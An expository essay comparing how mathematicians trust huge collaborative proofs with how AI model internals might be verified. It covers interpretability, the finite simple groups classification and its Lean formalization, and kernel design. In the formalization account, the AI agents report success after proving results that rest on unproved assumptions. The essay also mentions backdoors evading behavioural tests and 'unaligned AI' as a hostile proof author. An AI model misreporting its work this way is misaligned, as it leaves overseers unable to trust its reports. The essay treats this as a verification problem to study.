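# Verifying AI internals that no single person can fully understand: what mathematics has learned about trusting results too large to check alone

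## What would it mean to verify the inside of an AI model?

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside a trained neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. Developers shape that computation only indirectly, by designing the training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

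The largest models are too big for one person to study in full. Any thorough account of one would have to come from collective interpretability, in which many people or AI agents study the same model and none of them understands the whole. For decades, mathematicians have accepted some theorems whose proofs no single person has read from end to end, and they have developed ways of deciding when that is reasonable. Those practices may be useful for AI, but they were all developed for proofs, which are already arguments, whereas a model is an object that people have to make arguments about.

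### Proofs and proof assistants

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A proof is an argument that derives the statement from axioms and earlier theorems, with each step following from what came before. A lemma is a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one. Long proofs consist mostly of lemmas, so people can divide the work of writing and checking them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proof has special standing because a person can, in principle, go through it alone, without taking anyone's word for the result. In practice, the proofs in journals skip steps, rely on background that experts share, and often contain small mistakes.

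A formal proof is written in a language that makes every definition, rule and inference explicit, so a computer can check each step without understanding the ideas. Formalization means rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language. People, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. The most popular one is Lean.

### What a language model consists of

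A language model takes in text and gives a score to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. It computes these scores through a long chain of simple arithmetic, governed by numbers called weights, or parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers start with random weights and have the model predict the next word in a great deal of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of attempts, training stops and the weights are fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between a prompt and its answer, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers can read every weight, record every activation, and change either.

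GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is the specimen on which interpretability researchers have done much of their detailed work. It has 12 layers. For each token the model keeps a running list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer updates the list in two steps. First, 12 attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Each step adds its result to what is already there. Writing h for the lists of all the tokens together:

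h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they take to stand for one concept. The leading explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data whose features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely active.

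*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the geometry with three colours and two neurons. Red is the direction (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), and a purple such as (1, 1) is a mixture of the two. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, so any third colour has to point partly along or against red or blue, and reading off one colour picks up traces of another. This does little harm if the colours rarely occur together. Real networks seem to exploit this by representing far more features than they have neurons, while keeping the number of features active at any moment far below the number of neurons.

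To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a replacement network, a more readable network that stands in for part of the model. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. In the notation of Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, slightly simplified, it computes

SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h.

The matrix W_enc expands the model's list of activations into a much longer list. The function φ, which in its simplest version turns negative numbers into zero, and a penalty during training keep almost all of the long list at zero for any input. W_dec then rebuilds the original activations from the few entries that remain. Each of those entries is a candidate feature, with a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" that summarizes the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to reproduce the MLP's output.

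An explanation or replacement network never perfectly matches what the model computes, and how closely it matches is called its faithfulness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million entries spliced into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Reports that a model "has a feature for" something often describe the stand-in rather than the model itself.

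A circuit is a set of connected model parts said to carry out one task. The parts may be attention heads, neurons or features, depending on the researcher.

### Sizes, and why they mislead

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts its original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, though Scientific American reports that some put it closer to 10,000 pages. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. That proof has 17 million lines, which would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. Large language models have billions of weights, and some have trillions. At 500 numbers to a page, each billion weights would fill two million pages.

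Models are bigger than formal proofs, but they also differ in kind. A line of a formal proof is part of an argument, and a checker can reject it, but a weight of 0.0173 is neither true nor false. The closest mathematical counterpart of a trained model is an object that theorems are about, such as an enormous graph given as a complete list of its connections. Someone can have the whole list without knowing what is true of the graph.

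Mathematicians divide a proof into lemmas so that other people can follow it. A trained network comes divided only into the layers, heads and neurons of its architecture, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reviews the evidence that none of these units matches the way the network organises its computation. Interpretability also has no satisfactory formal definition yet of "feature", its most important term, whereas group theorists all share an exact definition of a group. Anyone who makes a claim about a model therefore has to choose the parts and the terms as well as supply the argument.

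Models do have one advantage. A researcher can run the same model any number of times, alter one activation, and see exactly what changes.

### A claim about one sentence

An interpretability claim describes what some part of a trained model computes on a specified set of inputs. The most studied example concerns what GPT-2 small writes after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Usually it adds "Mary", as a competent reader would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

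They claim that the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. One group of heads detects that "John" has already appeared. Another group steers attention away from both Johns. A third group, the name mover heads, acts at the end of the sentence and copies whichever name it attends to (reads from) into the answer. Since attention to the Johns is suppressed, that name is Mary.

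For the part about the name mover heads to be true, the heads would have to read mainly from the position of the unrepeated name in sentences from those templates. What they write would have to raise the score of whichever name they read. This would also have to be a main route by which the answer reaches the output.

The claim could be false in several ways. The heads might attend to whichever name comes first in the sentence. The store sentence can't rule this out, because Mary comes first. But if the opening is changed to "When John and Mary went to the store", the claim predicts attention to Mary, while the first-name rule predicts attention to John. Or the heads might attend to the right name while the answer comes from elsewhere in the network.

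An obvious test for that last possibility is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a model's activity to see what changes. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the regular name movers are gone, so still getting the answer "Mary" after the ablation does not refute the claim.

The claim also includes the set of inputs it covers. A result from 15 templates is evidence about sentences of those forms, and a claim about names in English prose generally would be much stronger. Even the behaviour to be explained depends on how one measures it. Wang and colleagues found that the right name outscored the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%. The gap probably comes at least partly from the scoring, because it is easier for the right name to outscore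 one other name than every other token in the vocabulary.

### Why right answers do not settle it

Testing only what a model does leaves most possible inputs unchecked. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts just ten tokens long, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes this point about safety testing and adds that methods limited to outputs have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour. Tests can also miss less sinister flaws. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model will do well on a test set if most of its photos also show fish being held.

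Even testing a model on every possible input would not show how it computes its answers. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. There are only 144 pairs of hours, so a tester could try them all. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on this kind of addition and found that small changes in the training settings or starting weights led to quite different algorithms. Some networks used a method called Clock, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Others used a method called Pizza, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. A perfect score on every pair would not show whether a network uses Clock, Pizza or both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that the two can run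 side by side in a single network.

The algorithm a model uses to add numbers matters when people want to know what the model will do in cases they haven't tried, though not when they only want sums. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that for any finite set of behavioural tests, a range of different mechanisms would produce the same results. Observing internal states can rule out some of these mechanisms, but the paper does not claim that today's interpretability tools rule out enough of them.

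Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of the same network, and a single circuit could support several interpretations. There may therefore be no single "circuit for this task", and researchers have to specify how they claim an explanation matches the network before anyone can call it correct.

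### Correct, justified, understood

Discussions of verification often conflate three questions: whether a claim is correct, whether anyone has good reason to believe it, and whether anyone understands why it holds. The Riemann hypothesis shows how these differ. It was correct throughout the many decades when nobody could prove it. A proof gave people good reason to believe it in November 2026, when *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified Alpöge's proof after a day of checking. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) Understanding was still to come, and the same statement looks forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

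There are other ways to have some of the three without the others. Someone who had tested GPT-2 small only on sentences that name Mary first would have some evidence for the first-name rule, but the rule could still be wrong. An explanation can also be easy to understand without being true. Anybody can follow the "discard the repeated name" procedure in a minute, and it would be just as easy to follow if GPT-2 small didn't use it. This is a particular hazard in interpretability, because researchers look for explanations that people can follow.

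To verify a claim, then, is to supply good reason to believe it. Verification cannot make the claim correct, and it need not bring understanding. How much a lack of understanding matters depends on what understanding is for. Sharkey and colleagues define it practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. De Toffoli and Duede want more from a proof, namely ideas that one mathematician can grasp and pass on to another. A large team might together meet the practical standard if each member could predict the part of the model they had studied, even though nobody on the team could explain the behaviour of the whole.

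## How did mathematicians come to trust proofs that no one person had checked?

The best-known proof of this kind is the classification of finite simple groups. No individual has ever read all of it (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2021, *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*), yet mathematicians have cited the result as an established theorem for decades. In October 2026 a computer checked every step, so researchers can now compare what experts believed about the proof with what it contained.

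### What the theorem states

A group is a collection of transformations that contains the combination of any two of its members and the reverse of each one. Axiom gives the example of a cube, which has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, because any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations. Doing any two of these rotations in a row has the same result as a single one of the 24.

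Many groups break down into smaller groups, much as 15 factors into 3 × 5. Groups that don't break down this way are called simple. More exactly, a subgroup N of a group G is normal if g·n·g⁻¹ is in N for every n in N and every g in G. A group with more than one element is simple if its only normal subgroups are itself and the subgroup containing just the identity, the transformation that changes nothing.

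Most of the groups on the classification's list belong to infinite families. One family is the cyclic groups of prime order, which are like the rotations of a polygon with a prime number of sides. Another is the alternating groups, each of which contains half the ways of reordering a set of five or more objects. Sixteen more families consist of groups of Lie type, which mathematicians construct over finite number systems. The other 26 groups, called sporadic, fit no family. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

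Much of the difficulty lies in proving that no finite simple group is missing from the list. Ronald Solomon, one of the main contributors, told Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, that discovering a new one would embarrass the people who say they have proved they know them all, whereas nobody is embarrassed when a chemist discovers a new element.

### How a hundred people divided the work

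The strategy was to suppose that the list is incomplete and derive a contradiction. If any finite simple group is missing, there must be a smallest missing one, G. Every simple group smaller than G is then on the list, so all the smaller groups inside G are built from known pieces (Testa, 2026). Mathematicians then had to use that fact to show that G is on the list too.

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every noncyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Because its number of elements is even, any such group G contains an involution, an element that cancels itself out when applied twice. The elements of G that commute with an involution t (those that give the same result whether applied before or after t) form a smaller group called the centralizer of t.

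Richard Brauer and Kenneth Fowler had already shown that only finitely many simple groups can have a given centralizer. Mathematicians could therefore take one possible centralizer at a time and work out which simple groups it could belong to. Sometimes this led them to a new group, such as the sporadic group with 175,560 elements that Zvonimir Janko discovered in 1965 (Remmert and Waldecker, *Big mathematics*, 2026).

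For a long time people worked on these problems piecemeal. Then in June 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan for the whole proof. It divided the possibilities for G into cases and showed which ones existing papers had settled, which were open, and where to expect trouble. Contributors have told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan looked good at the time but completely unrealistic. But it let a young mathematician take one case and finish it without mastering the rest. Gorenstein kept track of progress and talked people into attempting the hard cases, though the project never had a management team or a central office that collected results. In June 1976 Jon Alperin, another contributor, wrote to Feit that he felt "the ball game is over".

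Altogether, about 100 mathematicians contributed articles, and they wrote almost all of them between 1950 and the early 1980s.

### What people relied on instead of reading

Mathematicians constantly use one another's theorems without rereading the proofs. Anyone who needs Feit and Thompson's result can use its one-line statement without reading the 255-page proof. This is safe as long as somebody competent has checked the proof, but in the classification of finite simple groups it was often unclear whether anybody had.

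In 1970 Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein published a 260-page paper. Paul Fong, who described it for the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein admitted much the same about a 1969 paper by John Walter, and later told an interviewer that the referee couldn't follow it either. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take these cases from the historian Alma Steingart, who concludes that the field came to rely partly on personal trust and reputation to decide which results to accept.

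Group theorists knew the papers contained mistakes. They called a mistake a "local error" if experts could correct it with known methods and without changing the final result. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell build on this idea and call a proof fixable if the relevant community of experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. They acknowledge that nobody drew a clear line between local errors and serious ones, so a sceptic could reply that calling an error "local" just makes it sound harmless.

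The main argument that nothing serious had been missed was that somebody would have noticed. Gorenstein wrote in 1982 that so many people had worked on simple groups, from such different perspectives, that every significant configuration must have come up too often to be overlooked. People reason the same way when they hear no news of a war and conclude that none has broken out. The inference is good if competent people are looking, have had enough time, and would report what they found, and if the report would reach you.

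For missing groups, these conditions held fairly well. A new simple group was a major discovery, and several people were hunting for one. Thompson (1974) reported in *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI*, the last of a series of long papers, that his earlier work on one case was faulty because he had overlooked a group called ²F₄(2). He filled the gap and added the simple group inside ²F₄(2) to his main theorem.

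The same conditions were much weaker for errors in proofs. Mathematicians who find a mistake usually write to the author instead of publishing it, and few people want to reread a very long paper whose conclusion they already believe. Experts had doubts even about missing groups. A colleague once asked Thompson to imagine that the classification had missed one group and that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found it. When asked whether he ever would, Thompson said, "absolutely not. No chance."

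### A finished proof with a large hole in it

The proof was still incomplete when Gorenstein announced in a 1982 book that mathematicians had finished it in February 1981. Many accounts date the announcement to 1983. The work on one case in the plan, the quasithin groups, was partial, unpublished and flawed. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. Another correction followed in 2008, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

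For about twenty years, mathematicians cited a theorem whose proof lacked more than a thousand pages. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that group theorists may have been justified in believing in 1980 that the proof had no serious errors, but could not have known it. Still, the plan made the repair manageable. It specified what the quasithin case had to establish, so Aschbacher and Smith could work on that case without reopening the others.

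Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had meanwhile begun to rewrite the entire proof. They wanted to correct the local errors, use later ideas to shorten the argument, and collect everything in roughly one place. They were also running out of time, because some of the theorems that the proof relied on were so familiar to specialists that nobody had written them down. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said in 2015. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who promotes computer-checked mathematics, complained that the published proof still seemed to depend on papers that cited unpublished ones.

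In 1994 the rewrite was expected to run to 3,000 to 4,000 pages, but by 2015 Solomon was telling Thomas to expect 6,000 or 7,000. The rewrite has had some of the close reading that the original papers lacked. Its published list of corrections (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, 2022) names 18 readers who found errors.

### The computer check

The AI company Axiom Math began its own version of the classification on 1 October 2026. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the first-generation proof (the original, completed in 2004) in Lean. The initial plan drew on 139 papers and books and had 108 milestones, which the staff divided into about 380 tasks. By the end, the list of papers and books had grown to 715, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. This suggests that much of the argument lay outside the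 works the team started with.

机器之心 describes how the division of labour nearly failed. Agents claimed tasks much as programmers do on a software project, and many reported success after proving something slightly different from what the project needed. An agent would add an unproved assumption and derive the result from it. Lean accepted the proof because the result followed from the assumption. The staff had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. On 13 October the agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone. The team then split the remaining problems into smaller ones and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the intended result.

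After 24 days they had a complete proof of 43.1 million lines, about 1.2 million of which came from an earlier project, Qiuzhen-CFSG. The proof contains no placeholders for missing steps and assumes only Lean's standard axioms. A separate project, *FormaTheoria* (2026), had also formalized several of the major theorems that the classification needs, and a team led by Georges Gonthier had checked the Feit–Thompson theorem in another proof assistant, Coq, in 2012. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends specific tests for code that an AI system has written. But the proof settled the question that had worried group theorists for forty years by showing that the list is complete.

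But the agents logged hundreds of problems in the published proof, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that its team had to resolve. In *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 calls all 34 major logical errors, which is probably too strong. 机器之心 describes a mixture, from slips and omitted conditions to arguments that had to be redone.

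One of the 34 was in Aschbacher and Smith's book, which had closed the quasithin gap. A lemma in the book stated that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a group, SL₂(5), for which one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true, but later steps relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the argument to cover the cases this left open.

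### Where the published argument broke

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. To define an unbalanced group, let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements, and let C(t) be the centralizer of an involution t. A group is unbalanced, as Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains, if for some involution t

O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

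The classification identifies a group from the centralizers of its involutions. In an unbalanced group, one of those centralizers contains an odd-sized piece that does not come from the odd-sized part of the whole group, which makes the centralizer harder to interpret. The theorem on unbalanced groups determines which simple groups can cause this. It was still a conjecture when Gilman and Solomon (1979) described their paper, *Finite groups with small unbalancing 2-components*, as "one link in a chain of results" that would prove it.

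The agents were following an argument that John Walter published in 1986. Walter considered a particular family of simple groups and assumed that when an involution acts on one of them, the simple group inside the involution's centralizer also belongs to the family.

The counterexample starts from the group PSL₂(49). Its elements are 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 and entries from a number system of 49 elements, and a matrix counts as the same element as its negative. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of this group. Doing it twice raises every entry to the 49th power, which changes nothing because x⁴⁹ = x in this number system, so the symmetry is an involution. Matrices with entries from the smaller number system of 7 elements do not change at all, and they form the group PSL₂(7). Walter's family contains PSL₂(49) but excludes PSL₂(7), so the operation leads outside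 the family.

This refuted a step in Walter's proof and left the truth of the theorem open. The team could have switched to the argument in the second-generation rewrite, but 虎嗅网 reports that this would have meant formalizing many new results. They consulted Lyons and Solomon instead. A theory that Solomon had developed in 1976 provided another route, and the agents used it to prove a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which supplied what the classification needed. The company's mathematicians later found a shorter route that used first-generation methods and did not need the new theorem.

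It is hard to say whether this was a local error. The first repair took new mathematics, which the definition of fixability rules out. The second did not, but people found it only after the problem was no longer urgent. Either way, the group theorists had described their proof roughly correctly, since its errors were repairable and the list was correct. They were less right that somebody would notice the errors, because this one had been in print for forty years. It was also in a likely place, since Walter already had a reputation for local errors and Gorenstein had publicly admitted to not reading one of Walter's earlier papers in full.

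### What reuse can catch

Walter's mistake shows the limits of an argument mathematicians often make, that a much-used theorem is safe because an error would have caused trouble somewhere. Using a theorem tests its statement, and the Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, so nobody who used it could have run into a contradiction. Only someone who went back to the proof, or who needed the false intermediate step for something else, could have found the mistake.

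That is good enough for many purposes. A mathematician applying the classification cares whether the list is complete and can tolerate a bad argument in a 1986 paper. But mathematicians borrow methods as well as results, and the reuse of a result is no reason to trust the methods in its proof.

The classification is also only one case, and an unusually favourable one. Few theorems have had so many able people looking for counterexamples for so long. Since the theorem was true, we can't learn from it how long mathematicians would have taken to discover a false one. The figure of 34 is not an error rate, because it depends on which papers the team followed and what the company considered noteworthy. Two of the people who understood the original work were still available to help with the repair, but they would not have been thirty years later.

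### Who knows a theorem that nobody has read?

Philosophers wrote about this kind of dependence long before the computer check. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work it reports. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any single member.

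Both options fit the classification reasonably well, but they assume that someone in the group has the evidence for each part. Fong's review gives a reason to doubt that assumption. A reader might have trusted the 260-page paper because it had been reviewed, while the reviewer trusted the authors. Even a long chain of trust like this can include only one person who has looked at the evidence, and in Walter's case that person had made a mistake.

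In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko defended a stricter idea of proof in response to the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases. Tymoczko held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over all of it and so come to know the conclusion. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fails this test even though people wrote it, because no one can look over 15,000 pages.

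Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that anyone who holds Tymoczko's view must drop the requirement, apply it to communities, or deny that anyone had proved the classification. They favour applying it to communities. NASA can know how to build a space shuttle when one employee knows the software and another the fuel, as long as others know how the parts fit together. They argue that the group theory community likewise knew the proof in 2004, because each contributor understood a part and some people understood how the parts connected.

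The account seems right about the kind of knowledge involved. But it assumes that contributors understood their own proofs, and Walter's proof contained a false step that Walter did not know about, so in 2004 the parts along that route did not add up to a proof. Asking each specialist whether their part was sound would not have revealed this, because Walter would have said yes. A community can be wrong about whether it has this kind of knowledge, so it needs some way of checking other than asking its members.

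In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem because mathematicians read its proof, discuss it, simplify it, and use the result in their own work, not because of the written proof alone. They were criticizing program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that software does what it should. They concluded that these proofs would never deserve the same confidence, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read or discuss them.

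They were right that mathematicians came to believe the classification through a social process, though that process involved less reading than they described. Their prediction about machine-checked proofs has held up badly. No one will ever read 43.1 million lines of Lean, but producing them exposed a mistake that decades of discussion had missed. People still had a role. The counterexample is short enough for a group theorist to check by hand, and the repair began with a conversation between Axiom's staff and two experts.

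### Two errors in sixty papers

Mistakes like the one in Walter's paper can also go unnoticed in far shorter work than the classification. In his talk slides, *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, describes lecturing in 1999 and 2000 on one of his own papers while another leading mathematician, Pierre Deligne, checked each step. A key lemma turned out to be wrong, although several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 without noticing. Voevodsky reached the same main theorems by another route, so here too people had been relying on true results with a faulty proof.

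Another case took longer to resolve. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov announced a result, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson published a counterexample. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and decided that it did not apply. Voevodsky did not accept that the result was false until 2013. By his account, other researchers had quietly stopped using it in the meantime, but nobody came forward to settle whether it was true.

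Two errors in about 60 papers is a good record, according to Nautilus, but Voevodsky worried about why nobody had caught them. He said that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles arguments people know to be correct "is hardly ever checked in detail". Reputation is useful for deciding what to read first, but it leads readers to check less closely the authors whose mistakes will spread furthest. Voevodsky spent much of the rest of his career on foundations for mathematics that a computer could check.

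### When experts cannot agree: the abc conjecture

In these cases the experts eventually agreed about what was wrong, but in the long dispute over the abc conjecture they have not.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers a + b = c that share no common factor. Usually c is smaller than r, the product of the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is only 30. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy c > r^(1+ε).

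In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that presented a proof of the abc conjecture. They relied on a theory he had developed largely alone over many years, and few other number theorists could follow it. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. In their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they argued that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper has a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating certain objects as identical when the theory has to keep them distinct. A journal published by Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers in 2020. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Few people who had not already accepted the proof seem to have changed their minds.

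The dispute had some of the features that had helped the classification. There was a written proof, and competent critics had examined it and named the exact step they thought was wrong. But group theorists all agreed on what their definitions meant, so a lemma meant the same thing to the person who proved it and the person who used it. When the agents produced PSL₂(49), there was nothing left to argue about. The two sides in Kyoto could not agree on when two objects count as the same, so they could not agree on what would show that Corollary 3.12 was wrong.

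Reuse could also do little to test Mochizuki's theory. Hardly anyone outside his circle could use it to prove anything else, so any errors were unlikely to show up in other people's work. By contrast, many people had worked on simple groups with different methods and for different purposes, and they kept coming across one another's results. The people willing to vouch for Mochizuki's theory had mostly learned it from him or his close colleagues, so their agreement added less than the same number of independent opinions would have.

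Mathematicians came to trust a proof divided among many people when everyone read the statement of each part the same way and a plan showed that the parts together covered every case. They also needed people outside the original team who could find a mistake and had some reason to look for one. The classification of finite simple groups met these conditions unevenly. Its worst problems arose where it fell short, such as in the quasithin case, which people had counted as done, and in Walter's long papers, which few had the patience to read.

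On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month earlier, announced a proof of the abc conjecture and many other results in number theory. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that Alpöge and a colleague had worked "heavily heavily" with the AI model Claude. The initial release included 41 Lean files, which, according to Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026), stated the results formally with placeholders for the proofs. A completed Lean proof would establish that the conjecture is true but not whether Corollary 3.12 holds, just as the truth of the Unbalanced Group Theorem had not revealed that Walter's argument was wrong.

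## How does a proof assistant let strangers build on one another's work?

A proof assistant makes disputes like the one over Mochizuki's proof much harder to sustain, because every definition is explicit. A small part of the software, the kernel, also checks every step of the proof. If the kernel works correctly, readers don't need to rely on the author's reputation, as group theorists often did, and the author can be a person, a search program or an AI system.

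### A very small proof

Take the statement "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". In Lean, someone could prove it like this:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names and states the theorem. A and B can be any propositions, ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The other two lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The first tactic assumes A ∧ B and names that assumption h. The second puts together the right and left halves of h, in that order.

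The kernel never receives these instructions. Lean runs them first, and they produce an expression, the proof term:

```lean
fun (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type its author says it has. This term is a function that takes a proof of A ∧ B and returns a proof of B ∧ A. The kernel works through it from the inside:

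1. By assumption, h is a proof of A ∧ B.
2. `And.right` takes a proof of an "and" statement and returns a proof of its second half, so `And.right h` proves B.
3. `And.left` returns a proof of the first half, so `And.left h` proves A.
4. `And.intro` takes two proofs and returns a proof of the two statements joined by "and". It receives a proof of B and then a proof of A, so the result proves B ∧ A.
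5. The whole function therefore has the type A ∧ B → B ∧ A. The kernel compares this with the statement of the theorem, finds that they match, and accepts the proof.

If the author had left the two halves in their original order, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term.

Tactics can be far more complicated than these, and they can contain bugs. An AI system may make thousands of failed attempts before it finds a proof. None of this affects the result, because the kernel examines only the finished term. According to Lean's reference manual, a tick mark beside a theorem means that the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

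### Two designs for the kernel

Robin Milner worked out one of the two classic designs for proof assistants in the 1970s, for a system named LCF. A theorem in this design is a special kind of data that any part of the program can use but only the kernel can create. The kernel offers a short list of functions, one for each rule of inference. To prove the example above, a program would have the kernel create the theorem that A ∧ B follows from A ∧ B, apply the rules that extract B and A, combine the two, and turn the assumption into the "if" part of the result. Since no other code can create a theorem, every theorem in the program must have come from valid steps, and the program can discard the steps themselves.

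Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use the other design and keep the proof term, also called a proof object. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that people can print this object, store it, and replay it later. They can also give it to an independent checker, a separately written program that checks the proof again.

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that proof objects are a mistake. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) was a response to a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that had just exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Paulson argued that Milner's design already protects the kernel, so storing whole proofs wastes memory. Supporters of proof objects say that a second program can catch the first one's mistakes, but Paulson knew of no case in which this had happened, and the false disproof had also passed an independent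 checker, nanoda.

Paulson's other objection was that systems with proof objects put too much into the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated recursive types, and the bug was in the code for those rules. Isabelle's developers construct such types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the construction cannot make a false theorem provable.

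Two days later Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), published *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, which does not mention Paulson but answers some of the same points. Getting past both programs had required two unrelated bugs, one in each, and nanoda's had already been fixed, though not in the copy that was tested. An AI system then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura also argued that proof terms let the kernel run in a separate process, away from any code a malicious author might have written.

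The later catches only partly answer Paulson, because people were looking for bugs at the time and nobody was relying on the faulty proofs. They also don't weaken the case for smaller kernels. But proof objects have another advantage when strangers work together: the recipient of a proof can check it without running the author's software. When Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people checked it with con-leche, a program Breitner had only just created (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with con-leche and three other extra kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them.

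Lean's manual now recommends exporting and rechecking a proof when its author might be hostile, and its examples include "unaligned AI". This much checking might have seemed excessive in 2016, when Andrej Bauer's blog, Mathematics and Computation, described mathematics as a cooperative activity in which people can deal with mistakes easily and give up on a proof that takes too much effort to verify.

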